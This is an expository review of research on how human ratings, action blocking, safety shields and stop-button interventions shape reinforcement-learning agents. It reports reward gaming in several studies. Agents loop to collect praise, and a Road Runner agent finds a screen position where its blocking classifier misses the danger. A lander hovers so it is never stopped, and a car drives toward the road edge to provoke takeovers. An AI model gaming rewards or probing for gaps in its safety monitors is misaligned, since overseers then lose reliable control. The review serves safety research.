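One test showed that TAMER can also lose good behaviour. The trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once, and it moved forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the stored value of staying still. With COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened the behaviour. These comparisons are informal, and the trainer was an expert who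 used the strategies COACH was designed for.

### Generous praise and early hints

People tend to praise more than they criticise, even when the agent is doing badly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated kitchen robot called Sophie to bake a cake. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's ratings were positive. Most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly.

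Knox and Stone found the same pattern in data from two earlier experiments, where 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than criticism and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers were teaching Tetris-playing programs that could not clear even ten lines a game. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people want to encourage the learner, or that they stop criticising when it doesn't seem to react.

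Some trainers also praise an agent for being in a safe place, whether or not it is moving toward its goal. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Fifteen of them mostly praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised almost any step onto the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they probably didn't rate the dog this way because they misunderstood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

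An agent trained by someone in this second group could learn to keep out of the garden without learning to reach the house. It might look timid, but the instructions had ruled out the garden here too, so the ratings don't show whether the trainers feared it.

The timing of feedback can also cause confusion. Fifteen of Sophie's 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. But Sophie's learning method always applied the reward to her last action. Similarly, if a nervous trainer scolded a robot because it was about to approach a cliff, the robot might learn to avoid the harmless step it had just taken.

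### When an agent adds up the ratings

Generous praise causes a different problem for an agent that tries to maximise its total reward over time. If walking in a circle earns more praise than criticism, the agent can keep collecting praise by circling for ever. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

In the garden experiment, 36 of the 39 trainers created at least one such circuit. One loop took the dog up the path, down through the garden and back to its starting point. On a scale from −1 (the worst punishment) to 1 (the best reward), the loop's six steps earned an average total of 1.20. When asked, 35 of the 39 trainers said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than no feedback at all. They seem to have known that a dog would find such a loop worthwhile, but they rewarded it anyway. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell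 the learner which actions are right, not as a reward for it to accumulate.

People reduce their praise slowly as the learner improves. In a later experiment, the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row before walking the same loop. By then the loop's total reward was no longer clearly above zero, though people were still praising correct steps along the path.

How much a circuit matters depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next rating, as in TAMER. With γ = 0.99, a circuit that earns 0.5 per step is worth

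0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

If reaching the goal earns a single reward of 10 and ends the run, the agent would do better to keep circling, because finishing would stop the praise.

Knox and Stone tested this by having people train a simulated robot to find its way through a small maze. The value of γ varied between groups, with higher values making the robot look further ahead. Robots that looked further ahead did worse, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was large (p = 0.0006). When the researchers examined what 42 of the robots had learned about their trainers' ratings, they found at least one positive circuit in 35.

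They also reused ratings from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. With γ = 1, all 19 sets of ratings led to the worst possible performance. The cars that failed to reach the top received more predicted praise than the cars trained with γ = 0.

Constant criticism creates the opposite incentive, because the agent can stop the criticism by ending the run. This is useful if only reaching the goal ends the run, but it can be disastrous if failure ends it too. Suppose a trainer gives a robot −1 for every step and −5 for falling off a cliff. Walking 12 steps to the goal totals −12, while stepping off the edge on the second step totals −7. The robot would learn to jump, even though the trainer rated the fall most harshly.

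Knox and Stone reduced both problems by making the task continuous. When the robot reached the goal, it returned to the start and its later ratings still counted, so it lost nothing by finishing. The change also helped when they added a black pit closer to the start than the goal was. With γ = 0.99, robots in the continuous version were significantly more likely to reach the goal ten times than robots whose runs ended at the goal or the pit.

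The method worked well when the robot could recalculate the value of every square after each rating, but this is impossible in most realistic tasks. Another version, which mainly updated squares near the robot, took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the version that updated every square. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made the familiar squares look attractive, while the distant ones kept their starting value of zero. If so, a robot that stays on familiar squares may have learned to do so from too much praise.

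Looking ahead can also help an agent go beyond its trainer's advice. In the continuous maze without the pit, Knox and Stone started 19 successful robots trained with γ = 0.99 from squares off the usual route. Eighteen reached the goal from every square tested. When the researchers blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 found another way, while none of the successful robots with γ below 0.9 did. An agent that has learned where the goal is might therefore find a better route than its trainer had in mind, whereas one that only follows her step-by-step ratings is more likely to copy her detours.

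### The missing test

No study has turned up that directly tests whether people training an agent in a maze or near a cliff teach it a longer route because the short one looks dangerous. Dandekar and colleagues came close, but they used real people only to study the feedback, and simulated trainers to study its effect on agents.

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) also used simulated trainers. Five of them judged whether each move in a grid with cliffs was the best one, and sometimes erred at random. If the agent kept only the first verdict on each move, the trainers' mistakes often trapped it in loops. When the trainers were right less than 80% of the time on average, this agent needed almost twice as many training steps as one that asked again about doubtful verdicts.

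Asking again would do little about a fear that the trainers shared. The system's probability of asking again is 1 minus its confidence in the verdict. Suppose it has learned to regard each of the five trainers as 80% reliable, and all five reject the short route. Treating their opinions as independent, it calculates:

Probability that they are right = 0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.999

Confidence = 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998

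The system would ask again only about once in 500 times. If all five had rejected the route because they overestimated the same danger, it would still treat their agreement as strong evidence that they were right.

A direct test could use a grid like the one Cen and colleagues built to compare learning methods without human trainers. Their grid has a short route beside a cliff and a safer detour, set up to earn about the same on average. In this test, the short route should earn slightly more. Researchers could tell some trainers the true chance of a fall and let others judge it for themselves, then train agents on each group's ratings. If only the second group's agents learned the detour, the trainers' misjudgement would be the likely cause. Training would have to continue long after the agents had stopped wandering, because otherwise leftover praise for an early improvement could produce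 the same detour.

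## Atari agents whose dangerous moves a person blocked

A rating comes after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action is disastrous. A supervisor who blocks the action prevents the harm, but she also limits what the agent can try. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran an early full test of this approach on three Atari games. They wanted to know whether an agent could learn a game without a single catastrophic move, and whether a program could learn to do the blocking.

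### From a person's blocks to an automatic blocker

The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, a form of table tennis, the agent had to keep its paddle out of a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting the barriers that protected it. In Road Runner, it had to avoid losing a life on the first level, which mostly meant running away from a coyote.

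A new agent then began to play at reduced speed while a supervisor watched every frame for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic move, the supervisor blocked it, the game received a safe move instead, and the agent received a penalty. The safe move was always "up" in Pong and the same move without firing in Space Invaders.

Each decision became a training example recording the screen, the agent's chosen move and whether the supervisor blocked it. The researchers trained a neural network on these examples to predict her decisions. This classifier then replaced her for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

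Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents whose dangerous moves were blocked caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Penalties alone did not work as well. Agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes, even in Pong, where one penalty outweighed the best score an agent could get. Saunders and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even a blocked agent that had mastered Pong still tried to enter the zone about once every 100 games. It stopped trying only when the researchers switched off its learning and made it always pick the move it rated highest. The classifier therefore had to stay in place to block the occasional dangerous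 move, although the agent had learned to avoid most of them.

Road Runner shows why a designer might want a very strict classifier, because an agent that gains from a forbidden move will keep searching until it finds the cases the classifier misses. In this game, agents can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier failed to recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

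### The price of missing nothing

The classifier scores each move and blocks any that score above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted it to miss no catastrophes, so they accepted that it would also block some safe moves. Their method starts with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe moves, and raises it until the agent can learn the task.

The classifier adds extra caution because it also blocks actions that look somewhat similar to those the supervisor blocked, though she may have blocked only what she thought was catastrophic. Once the agent can learn the game, the method gives designers no reason to raise the threshold further, even if the agent is learning a roundabout way to play.

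Because catastrophic moves are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose 1 move in 10,000 is catastrophic, and a classifier catches every catastrophe but wrongly blocks 1% of safe moves. In 10,000 moves, it makes:

Correct blocks: 1

Wrong blocks: 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100

The ratio gets worse as the agent improves. While the supervisor was watching Pong, about 1 move in 166 was catastrophic. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, the figure was about 1 in 100,000. If the classifier's error rate stayed at 1%, the number of wrong blocks would change as follows:

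| Share of moves that are catastrophic | Safe moves blocked for each catastrophic one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 166 | 1.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

The 1% is only an illustration, since the published results report scores and catastrophes but not the number of wrongly blocked moves. The effect also depends on which safe moves the classifier blocks. Losing a random 1% of its moves may barely affect an agent, because it can try again a moment later. But if the classifier always blocks the first step onto the best route, the agent can never take that route, and the penalty makes this worse by teaching it not to try.

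Rare catastrophes also make the classifier expensive to train. Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time by multiplying the seconds she needs per move, the number of moves per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the classifier has to see:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

If the agent had made only one catastrophic move in 100,000 at the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

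Better statistical methods can control how many dangers a classifier misses, but they do not remove the influence of the supervisor's caution. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask a person to stop recordings of a robot whenever it becomes unsafe. They use these stops to build an alarm that misses, on average, no more than a chosen share of the runs that person would have stopped. If the person stops the robot early, when a collision only seems likely, the alarm will "reflect their level of caution". The guarantee therefore covers whatever the person considers unsafe, whether or not it is. They also note that demanding fewer misses can lead to more false alarms.

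Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this trade-off in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a movable block. The simulator, not a person, labelled the moves as safe or dangerous. The researchers compared classifiers that received different summaries of the camera image, including the one the ball's planning program used and one built specifically to predict danger.

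| Share of dangerous moves the classifier may miss | Safe moves refused, planner's summary | Safe moves refused, danger summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The planner's summary had lost almost all information about the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same move was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The classifier using the planner's summary gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the move in 484 pairs and allowing it in the other 116.

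Mootz and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how many safe moves a filter must refuse if it sorts similar situations into groups and makes one decision per group. To block every dangerous move in its data, the filter must refuse every safe move that shares a group with a dangerous one. A summary that separates safe moves from dangerous ones can reduce these refusals without letting dangerous moves through, but a lower threshold cannot. An evaluator who finds an overcautious agent should therefore check what information the classifier received before attributing the caution to the supervisor's risk aversion.

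### A harmless zone and an unused tactic

In ordinary Pong, nothing bad happens at the bottom of the screen. The researchers banned the area only to have something simple to test, so an agent that stays out of it is a clear case of inherited caution.

Saunders and colleagues also attached the same classifier to agents with different designs, including one they had previously trained to seek out the zone. The classifier kept all of them out of the zone and did not stop any of them from mastering Pong.

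The training examples record which moves the supervisor blocked but not why. A classifier trained on them can therefore enforce a pointless ban as reliably as a sensible one, even on agents the supervisor never watched. In Pong, the researchers could detect no harm from such a ban. They knew the zone was harmless and wanted the agents to avoid it anyway, so the ban did not distort what they meant to teach.

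Real supervisors may step in for reasons other than danger. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot arm as it trained on three tasks. The supervisors tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, and their corrections were often worse than what a well-trained robot would have done. A classifier that treated every takeover as a warning of danger would learn to block moves that were only slow. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by having two team members supervise and block only the catastrophes the team had defined, so their study can't show how much an anxious supervisor would block.

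The ban on hitting its own barriers in Space Invaders kept the agent from using a tactic in which a player shoots a narrow slit through a barrier and attacks from behind it. Saunders and colleagues report that the agent did not appear to use this tactic without the ban, and that blocking it did not harm performance. This is good evidence that the ban did not hurt that agent, but weaker evidence that the ban is harmless in general, because a better player might have found a use for the slit. Comparing scores with and without blocking can reveal only the loss of tactics that an unblocked agent would have discovered.

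The same game provides the study's clearest example of an agent becoming more cautious than its supervisor intended. The agent starts on the left of the screen. After the supervisor blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalty. For many games it avoided most of the screen and never went under the other two barriers, although the supervisor had blocked only certain shots.

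This also kept the supervisor from collecting examples of the agent shooting the other barriers. The researchers estimated that she would have needed about 70 hours to collect enough. They solved the problem by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. Otherwise, the agent's caution would have left the classifier with little training data from most of the screen.

### When blocking leaves the best policy intact

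Blocking changes the game the agent is learning, because when the supervisor replaces a move and adds a penalty, that move has a new result and a new reward. In *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, a set of slides outlining the scheme, Evans describes the person as interactively defining a new decision problem. The best policy for this problem may differ from the best policy for the original game.

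Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "action pruning" for removing some of an agent's options. Pruning leaves the best policy intact only if it never removes an action that this policy needs. In their example, the supervisor blocks only moves into pits of lava on a grid. The squares beside the pits stay open, so the agent can still take a short route past them.

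A supervisor rarely knows the exact value of every action, so Abel and colleagues also give a rule for someone whose estimates may be wrong by up to β. She prunes an action only if her estimate of its value is more than 2β below her highest estimate. This never removes the best action, because even if she underrates it by β and overrates a rival by β, it appears at most 2β behind. By the same reasoning, any action that survives is at most 4β worse than the best one, though an agent that repeatedly chose poor but permitted actions could lose more in total.

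In the cliff example from the opening section, the trainer who overestimates the danger values the short route at −16 and the detour at −15. If she blocks whatever looks worse than her favourite, she removes the best route. Her estimate is wrong by 3 points, so under the rule she should block only routes that she values more than 6 points below the detour:

−15 − (2 × 3) = −21

The short route, worth −16, stays open, while the wandering route, worth −30, does not. The robot can then discover that the short route is better.

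The rule works only if she knows how wrong her estimates might be. The short route looks 1 point worse to her than the detour, so she will block it if she believes her estimates are off by less than half a point. An overconfident supervisor can follow the rule exactly and still block the best route.

The cliff is also harder to supervise than the Atari games. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a supervisor could prevent at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up just before it entered the zone. But the robot on the cliff falls by slipping, not by choosing to step over the edge, so there is no final bad decision to block. A supervisor who will accept no falls at all has to keep the robot off the whole route.

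Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent trained with an ideal filter can eventually do as well as the best policy that never fails. The ideal filter steps in only when a move would take the agent out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever. In tests with a simulated car, an approximate version of the filter prevented every safety violation during training, and the car scored at least as well as cars trained by two standard methods. Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive filter may still limit an agent's performance.

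The theorem measures losses against the best policy that never fails. In the cliff example, that policy is the detour, provided the detour has no risk of a fall. An ideal filter would block the short route, and the agent would lose nothing by this standard, but it would score 2 points less per run than a risk-neutral policy. The theorem applies only where designers have already decided that no failure is acceptable, so it can't be used to decide whether a 1% chance of a fall is worth taking.

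*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields, which are programs that use a model of the environment to block actions. Classical shields block any action that could lead to a bad outcome, however small the chance, so they may block most actions. Heck and colleagues prove that if designers allow some risk, no shield can always both keep the risk within the limit and avoid interfering with acceptable policies.

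In their proof's example, an agent is equally likely to reach either of two forks, and at each it can take a safe path or one that is certain to fail. The designers allow a 50% chance of failure. An agent that would take the bad path at only one fork is within the limit, but one that would take it at both is sure to fail. The shield has information only about the fork the agent has reached, not what the agent would have done at the other. To keep the second kind of agent within the limit, the shield must block the bad path at one fork or both, but this also interferes with an agent that would have taken the bad path only at a blocked fork and was already within the limit. Some over-blocking can therefore come from the guarantee, even if nobody has misjudged the danger.

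### What over-blocking costs

Mootz and colleagues also measured how refusing safe moves affected the ball's performance in this maze. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, though many other attempts ended in a collision. With the classifier that used the planner's summary, set to miss about 2% of dangerous moves, it reached only 39%. The classifier built on the danger summary was better at telling safe moves from dangerous ones, and with it the ball reached 72% again, with far fewer collisions than without a filter.

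In other experiments, greater safety sometimes came with lower reward, but not always. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one comparison in which a shielded agent had an 81.3% lower safety cost than an agent using another method, but earned 39.1% less reward. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shielded agent on a slippery cliff above lava earned high rewards early in training with only a few violations, while an unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

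Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a test with two roads that resembles the cliff and the detour. Agents on the safe road earned 5.12 and had no accidents. Those on the other road earned 9.57, but 40.1% of their runs became unsafe. These scores leave out any penalty for an accident, so the better choice depends on how bad an accident is:

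(9.57 − 5.12) / 0.401 ≈ 11.1

Blocking the risky road is worthwhile on average only if an accident loses the agent more than 11.1 points; below that, the shield makes a risk-neutral agent worse off. Agents took the risky road when the shield calculated the risk 75 steps ahead or fewer, and the safe road when it calculated the risk 100 steps ahead or more.

Blocking too much can also prevent a shield from correcting its mistakes. Brorholt and colleagues' shield is not given the true risks at the start, so it estimates them from the agent's experience. A cautious shield treats unfamiliar actions much like dangerous ones, so it may keep blocking a safe area because the agent never gets to test it. In a simulated aircraft task, cautious shields did not always lead to safer policies. Once the agent had found a tolerable route, the shield kept it there, although a safer route might have existed.

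Their remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its moves and choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones. In two of the five test environments, agents that always had to obey the shield missed better routes that the others found. The remedy is less useful where a single mistake is unacceptable, which is the situation Saunders and colleagues designed their scheme for. There, somebody has to check the blocked moves another way, such as by testing them in a simulator or reviewing the supervisor's decisions.

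## A lander that avoided being stopped by never landing

The simplest thing a supervisor can do is press a stop button, without suggesting a safer move or taking the controls. The agent then learns only that she found something unacceptable. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied what agents learn from this signal. In one experiment, an agent had to land a simulated spacecraft on a target area, and a simulated supervisor ended the flight whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground.

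The supervisor's rule forbade only dangerous descents, so a gentle landing would have satisfied it. The agent ended up far more cautious than she was because the rule also allowed hovering.

### Why hovering was as good as landing

The theory starts with the chance that the supervisor presses the button when the agent takes action a in state s. Pronovost and colleagues write this as φ(s, a), a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying it by the share of time the agent spends on that action in that state, d(s, a), and adding up the results gives the policy a score:

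I = sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

Suppose a lander spends 10% of its time dropping fast near the ground. The supervisor presses the button during half of that time and never otherwise, so the lander's score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A lander that touches down gently scores 0, and so does one that hovers until its fuel runs out. An agent trying only to lower this score has no reason to prefer landing gently to hovering.

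The set of policies with the lowest possible score depends on the supervisor. If she stops every action except the best one, the set contains only the best policy. If she stops only one bad action in one state, the set contains nearly every other policy, including many useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the stops are by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies in the set. When the gap is small, avoiding stops is enough to do the task well.

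The set can also exclude actions that the supervisor never stops. For example, a lander may break no rule by cutting its engine high above the ground, but if it can then no longer brake in time, the supervisor is certain to stop it later. A policy that never gets stopped therefore also has to avoid cutting the engine that early.

The "geometry" in the title comes from treating each policy's d(s, a) values as the coordinates of a point. The points fill a many-sided solid. Because the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, the policies with the lowest score lie on one flat face of the solid, or on an edge or a corner. This set of policies is smaller when the supervisor is more informative.

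### Picking one policy from the set

The stops can't determine which of these policies the agent uses, so that depends on the training method. The agent that hovered was trained with RLIF, which Luo, Dong and colleagues introduced in *RLIF* (2023). It gives the agent a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 for everything else. Designers don't have to write a reward for the task, and the method doesn't depend strongly on the expert acting perfectly.

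In Pronovost and colleagues' version, the training also favours policies that act more randomly, a common way to keep an agent exploring. They prove that when this preference is weak, RLIF amounts to learning with a reward of zero among the policies that avoid stops, so it picks the most random of them. This may be why the lander stayed up, because high above the ground it could vary its actions freely without risking a stop.

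Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from an earlier policy that already has some idea of the task, for instance from copying demonstrations. It penalises the agent both for stops and for departing from that policy. The number ω sets the weight of the second penalty. For a single decision, the result is:

New probability ∝ earlier probability × exp(−φ / ω)

In the lander experiments, ω was 0.001. If the supervisor is certain to stop an action, its probability is multiplied by exp(−1,000), which is practically zero. Actions she never stops keep their old proportions. Here is how the two methods would treat one hypothetical decision near the ground:

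| Action | Chance of a stop | Earlier policy | After RLIF | After RIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop fast | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Descend slowly | 0% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Climb away | 0% | 10% | 50% | 20% |

RIFT keeps the earlier policy's preference for going down, while RLIF discards it.

The researchers tested both methods with several kinds of simulated supervisor. In most lander experiments, the supervisor compared each action with the best one available and ended the flight if the action was worse by more than a set amount. The table gives the share of flights that succeeded without a supervisor after training.

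| How the supervisor behaved in training | RLIF | RIFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped bad actions at once | 62% | 99% |
| Reacted 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacted 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Had a 40% chance per flight of a needless stop | 58% | 97% |
| Had a 90% chance per flight of a needless stop | 67% | 91% |
| Had a 99% chance per flight of a needless stop | 59% | 61% |
| Overlooked 99% of the moments that called for a stop | 20% | 95% |

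The RLIF figures have margins of error of up to 25 percentage points, so RLIF's apparent improvement at 90% means little. RIFT's advantage is clear in every row except the one with a 99% chance of a needless stop.

With the narrower supervisor, who watched only for fast descents near the ground, both methods trained agents that avoided being stopped, but only RIFT's landed. RLIF's policies varied a good deal between training runs, as one would expect if the method gives little basis for choosing among them. In another simulation, a running task, RLIF produced an agent that bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

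Uninformative stops can make an agent reckless as well as timid. When the supervisor reacted only to the craft's horizontal movement, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, because it had learned nothing about vertical speed from the stops.

RIFT depends on the earlier policy to supply the goal. The researchers showed this with an earlier policy that had learned only to avoid stops. That policy landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve it. By the same logic, an earlier policy that already avoided landing would probably keep avoiding it. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that when more than one pattern of behaviour avoids stops equally well, any rule for choosing between them will be wrong for some possible task, so somebody has to supply information about the goal.

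### When the stops forbid the task

The hovering lander was free to land. A supervisor can also stop so many of the agent's actions that it can no longer do the task well. In that case, information about the goal is not enough to fix the problem.

The robot can follow the cliff for an average return of −13 or take the detour for −15. Suppose a supervisor stops it on the cliff route with probability q, each stop subtracts k from its return, and the run then continues.

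Cliff route: −13 − kq

Detour: −15

The robot switches to the detour once kq exceeds 2. If k is 10, it switches when the supervisor stops more than one run in five. If k is 100, which makes being stopped as bad as a fall, it switches when the supervisor stops more than one run in fifty.

This assumes that her stops don't prevent any falls. If they prevent all of them, the cliff route is worth −12 − kq, and the robot switches when kq exceeds 3. With k set to 100, a supervisor who steps in only on the 1% of runs that would have ended in a fall brings the value to −13, which is correct. One who steps in on 4% of runs brings it to −16, so she teaches the robot to take the detour, just as if she had overestimated the chance of a fall in her ratings.

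An agent trained only to avoid stops has no such threshold. It isn't penalized for extra steps, so even one stop in a thousand runs makes the cliff route worse than the detour. It also has no reason to prefer the detour to staying at home.

RIFT doesn't protect the robot from this kind of supervisor. Suppose its earlier policy took the cliff route 90% of the time, and the supervisor stops 1% of those runs. Treating the choice of route as one decision and using the lander's ω of 0.001, the odds of taking the cliff route become:

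9 × exp(−0.01 / 0.001) ≈ 0.0004

The robot would take the better route about once in 2,400 runs. With ω at 0.01, it would take that route 77% of the time. A larger ω therefore makes the agent more tolerant of rare stops, but the agent would still drop any action that the supervisor stopped every time.

RIFT got good results even when most flights had a needless stop, but those stops came at random, wherever the craft was, so the agent could do little to avoid them. A frightened supervisor's stops cluster around whatever frightens her, so an agent can learn to stay away from it.

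Pronovost and colleagues came closer to that situation in one experiment, where they widened the rule against fast descents to cover speeds that the expert pilot itself used. RIFT then approached the landing area more slowly than either the expert or its earlier policy, and some policies circled back to try again if the first attempt failed. This is a mild form of inherited caution, because the stops were too broad but still allowed a slow landing, which the agent found. A supervisor who panicked and stopped every approach to the ground would have left the agent no way to land without being stopped.

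In another test, the researchers removed the penalty for stops but let each stop end the flight. The lander still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed, because it lost all the reward it would have earned later in the flight. They solved this by ending the flight but still counting the estimated value of the next state, as if the flight had continued.

Ending the run has the opposite effect on a robot that is penalised for each step, because it ends the penalties. The robot might learn to get itself stopped, just as a constantly criticised robot might jump off the cliff to end the criticism.

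### The car that stayed parked

Real people have produced results like the lander's. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), people supervised a simulated car with their hands on a steering wheel. When danger approached, the supervisor took over and drove the car to safety. The car received no reward for reaching its destination. It learned to favour the supervisor's actions over its own and to keep takeovers rare.

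When each takeover carried a fixed penalty, the car learned to stay where it started. It completed none of its test drives, compared with 83% under the full method. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports the same outcome with a fixed penalty in a related system.

Li and colleagues suspect the timing of takeovers was to blame. A person takes a moment to react, and by then the car may already be correcting its mistake, so the penalty falls on the correction. A supervisor watching for danger also has little reason to take over from a parked car, which would have the same effect.

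Their solution is to compare what the car was doing with what the person did instead. They treat each set of controls as an arrow, and the penalty depends on the angle between the two:

Penalty = 1 − cos(angle)

The penalty is 0 if the car was already doing what the person did on taking over, and 2 if it was doing the opposite. The penalty for a late takeover is therefore small if the car had already begun to recover.

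Removing the takeover penalty altogether also failed. The car learned to drive straight for the edge of the road because this made the person take over, and the method assigned a high value to whatever the person did. It too completed none of its test drives. Each experiment involved only one person, and the researchers ran some of these comparisons only once, so the exact figures are less reliable than the observed behaviour.

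Even the successful car picked up some caution from its supervisors. It learned to drive slowly and to give way often at junctions, partly because people usually rescued it by slowing down. Slowing down is sensible in an emergency, but the car did it in ordinary traffic as well. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and describe it without measuring it. It is one of the more direct examples of a supervisor's caution ending up in an agent's behaviour.

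With supervision, the car caused about 30 safety violations during training, compared with about 2,770 for a car that was trained by a standard method and had a similar success rate in tests. Slow driving may be an acceptable tradeoff during training, but designers who want the car to drive normally afterwards have to correct it.

### Supervisors who ran out of patience

The supervisors described so far stepped in because of danger, or because the experimenters programmed them to react to bad actions. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, the eight supervisors tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. All eight were familiar with operating robots remotely. Their 24 training runs involved picking up, placing or assembling objects and produced about 200,000 recorded steps.

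The researchers found this pattern by training a program to do each task well, then using its estimates to judge how promising each situation was. Just before a takeover, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but its prospects had usually stopped improving or got worse.

A model based on this trend predicted takeovers better than one based on bad actions. On unseen data, it identified 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for the other model, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers. The best-fitting version flagged moments when the robot's prospects had fallen by at least 0.158 over nine steps, on a scale where success is worth 1. It was therefore detecting decline more than a complete lack of progress, and a supervisor who expects a failure might also react to decline.

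According to the description of the procedure, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If the researchers had asked them to do this, the result partly reflects the instructions. The tasks also posed little danger, because the robot arm and the can it might drop were simulated. The study is good evidence that people step in for reasons other than fear, but it can't show how often fear would make them step in if something valuable were at risk.

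Impatient supervisors could teach an agent to be hasty instead of cautious. If they take over whenever it is slow, an agent that tries to avoid takeovers has a reason to hurry.

People's corrections were often poor. After a correction, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best action, compared with 1.91 times in demonstrations, where people did the whole task themselves. In 30.1% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from its goal. Still, depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, so the corrections contained some useful guidance.

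Some of the poor corrections may only reflect a different plan. A person who wants to grasp an object from the left will pull the robot away from a good approach on the right. The trained robots often ended up choosing actions with higher estimated values than the ones people had shown them.

### Treating a correction as a suggestion

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for steps when a person was in control. This encourages the robot to try similar actions, and the task reward then determines whether those actions are good.

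An ordinary learning method would also credit this bonus to the mistake that led to the takeover, because an action's value includes the rewards that follow it. In the simulations, the bonus was 0.025 per step, so a 20-step takeover would add 0.5, half the reward for completing the task. The robot might then learn to get into trouble on purpose, much like the car that drove for the edge of the road.

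Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of each action's value. One counts only the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the first estimate. The robot uses the second estimate to choose its actions, so the bonus raises the value of a corrected step by at most 0.025 and doesn't raise the value of the mistake before it.

The bonus also fades as the robot improves, because people step in less often and corrected steps make up a smaller share of the experience it learns from. In principle, poor corrections can slow the robot's early learning without changing what it finally learns.

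This works less well with an anxious supervisor. If she keeps taking over from a robot that is already competent, corrected steps remain common and the bonus keeps influencing what it learns. The standard version of Q-OIL also trains the robot to copy corrections directly, with a fixed weight of 0.1. But Q-OIL doesn't penalise whatever came before a takeover, so a nervous takeover on the cliff wouldn't by itself mark the route as bad.

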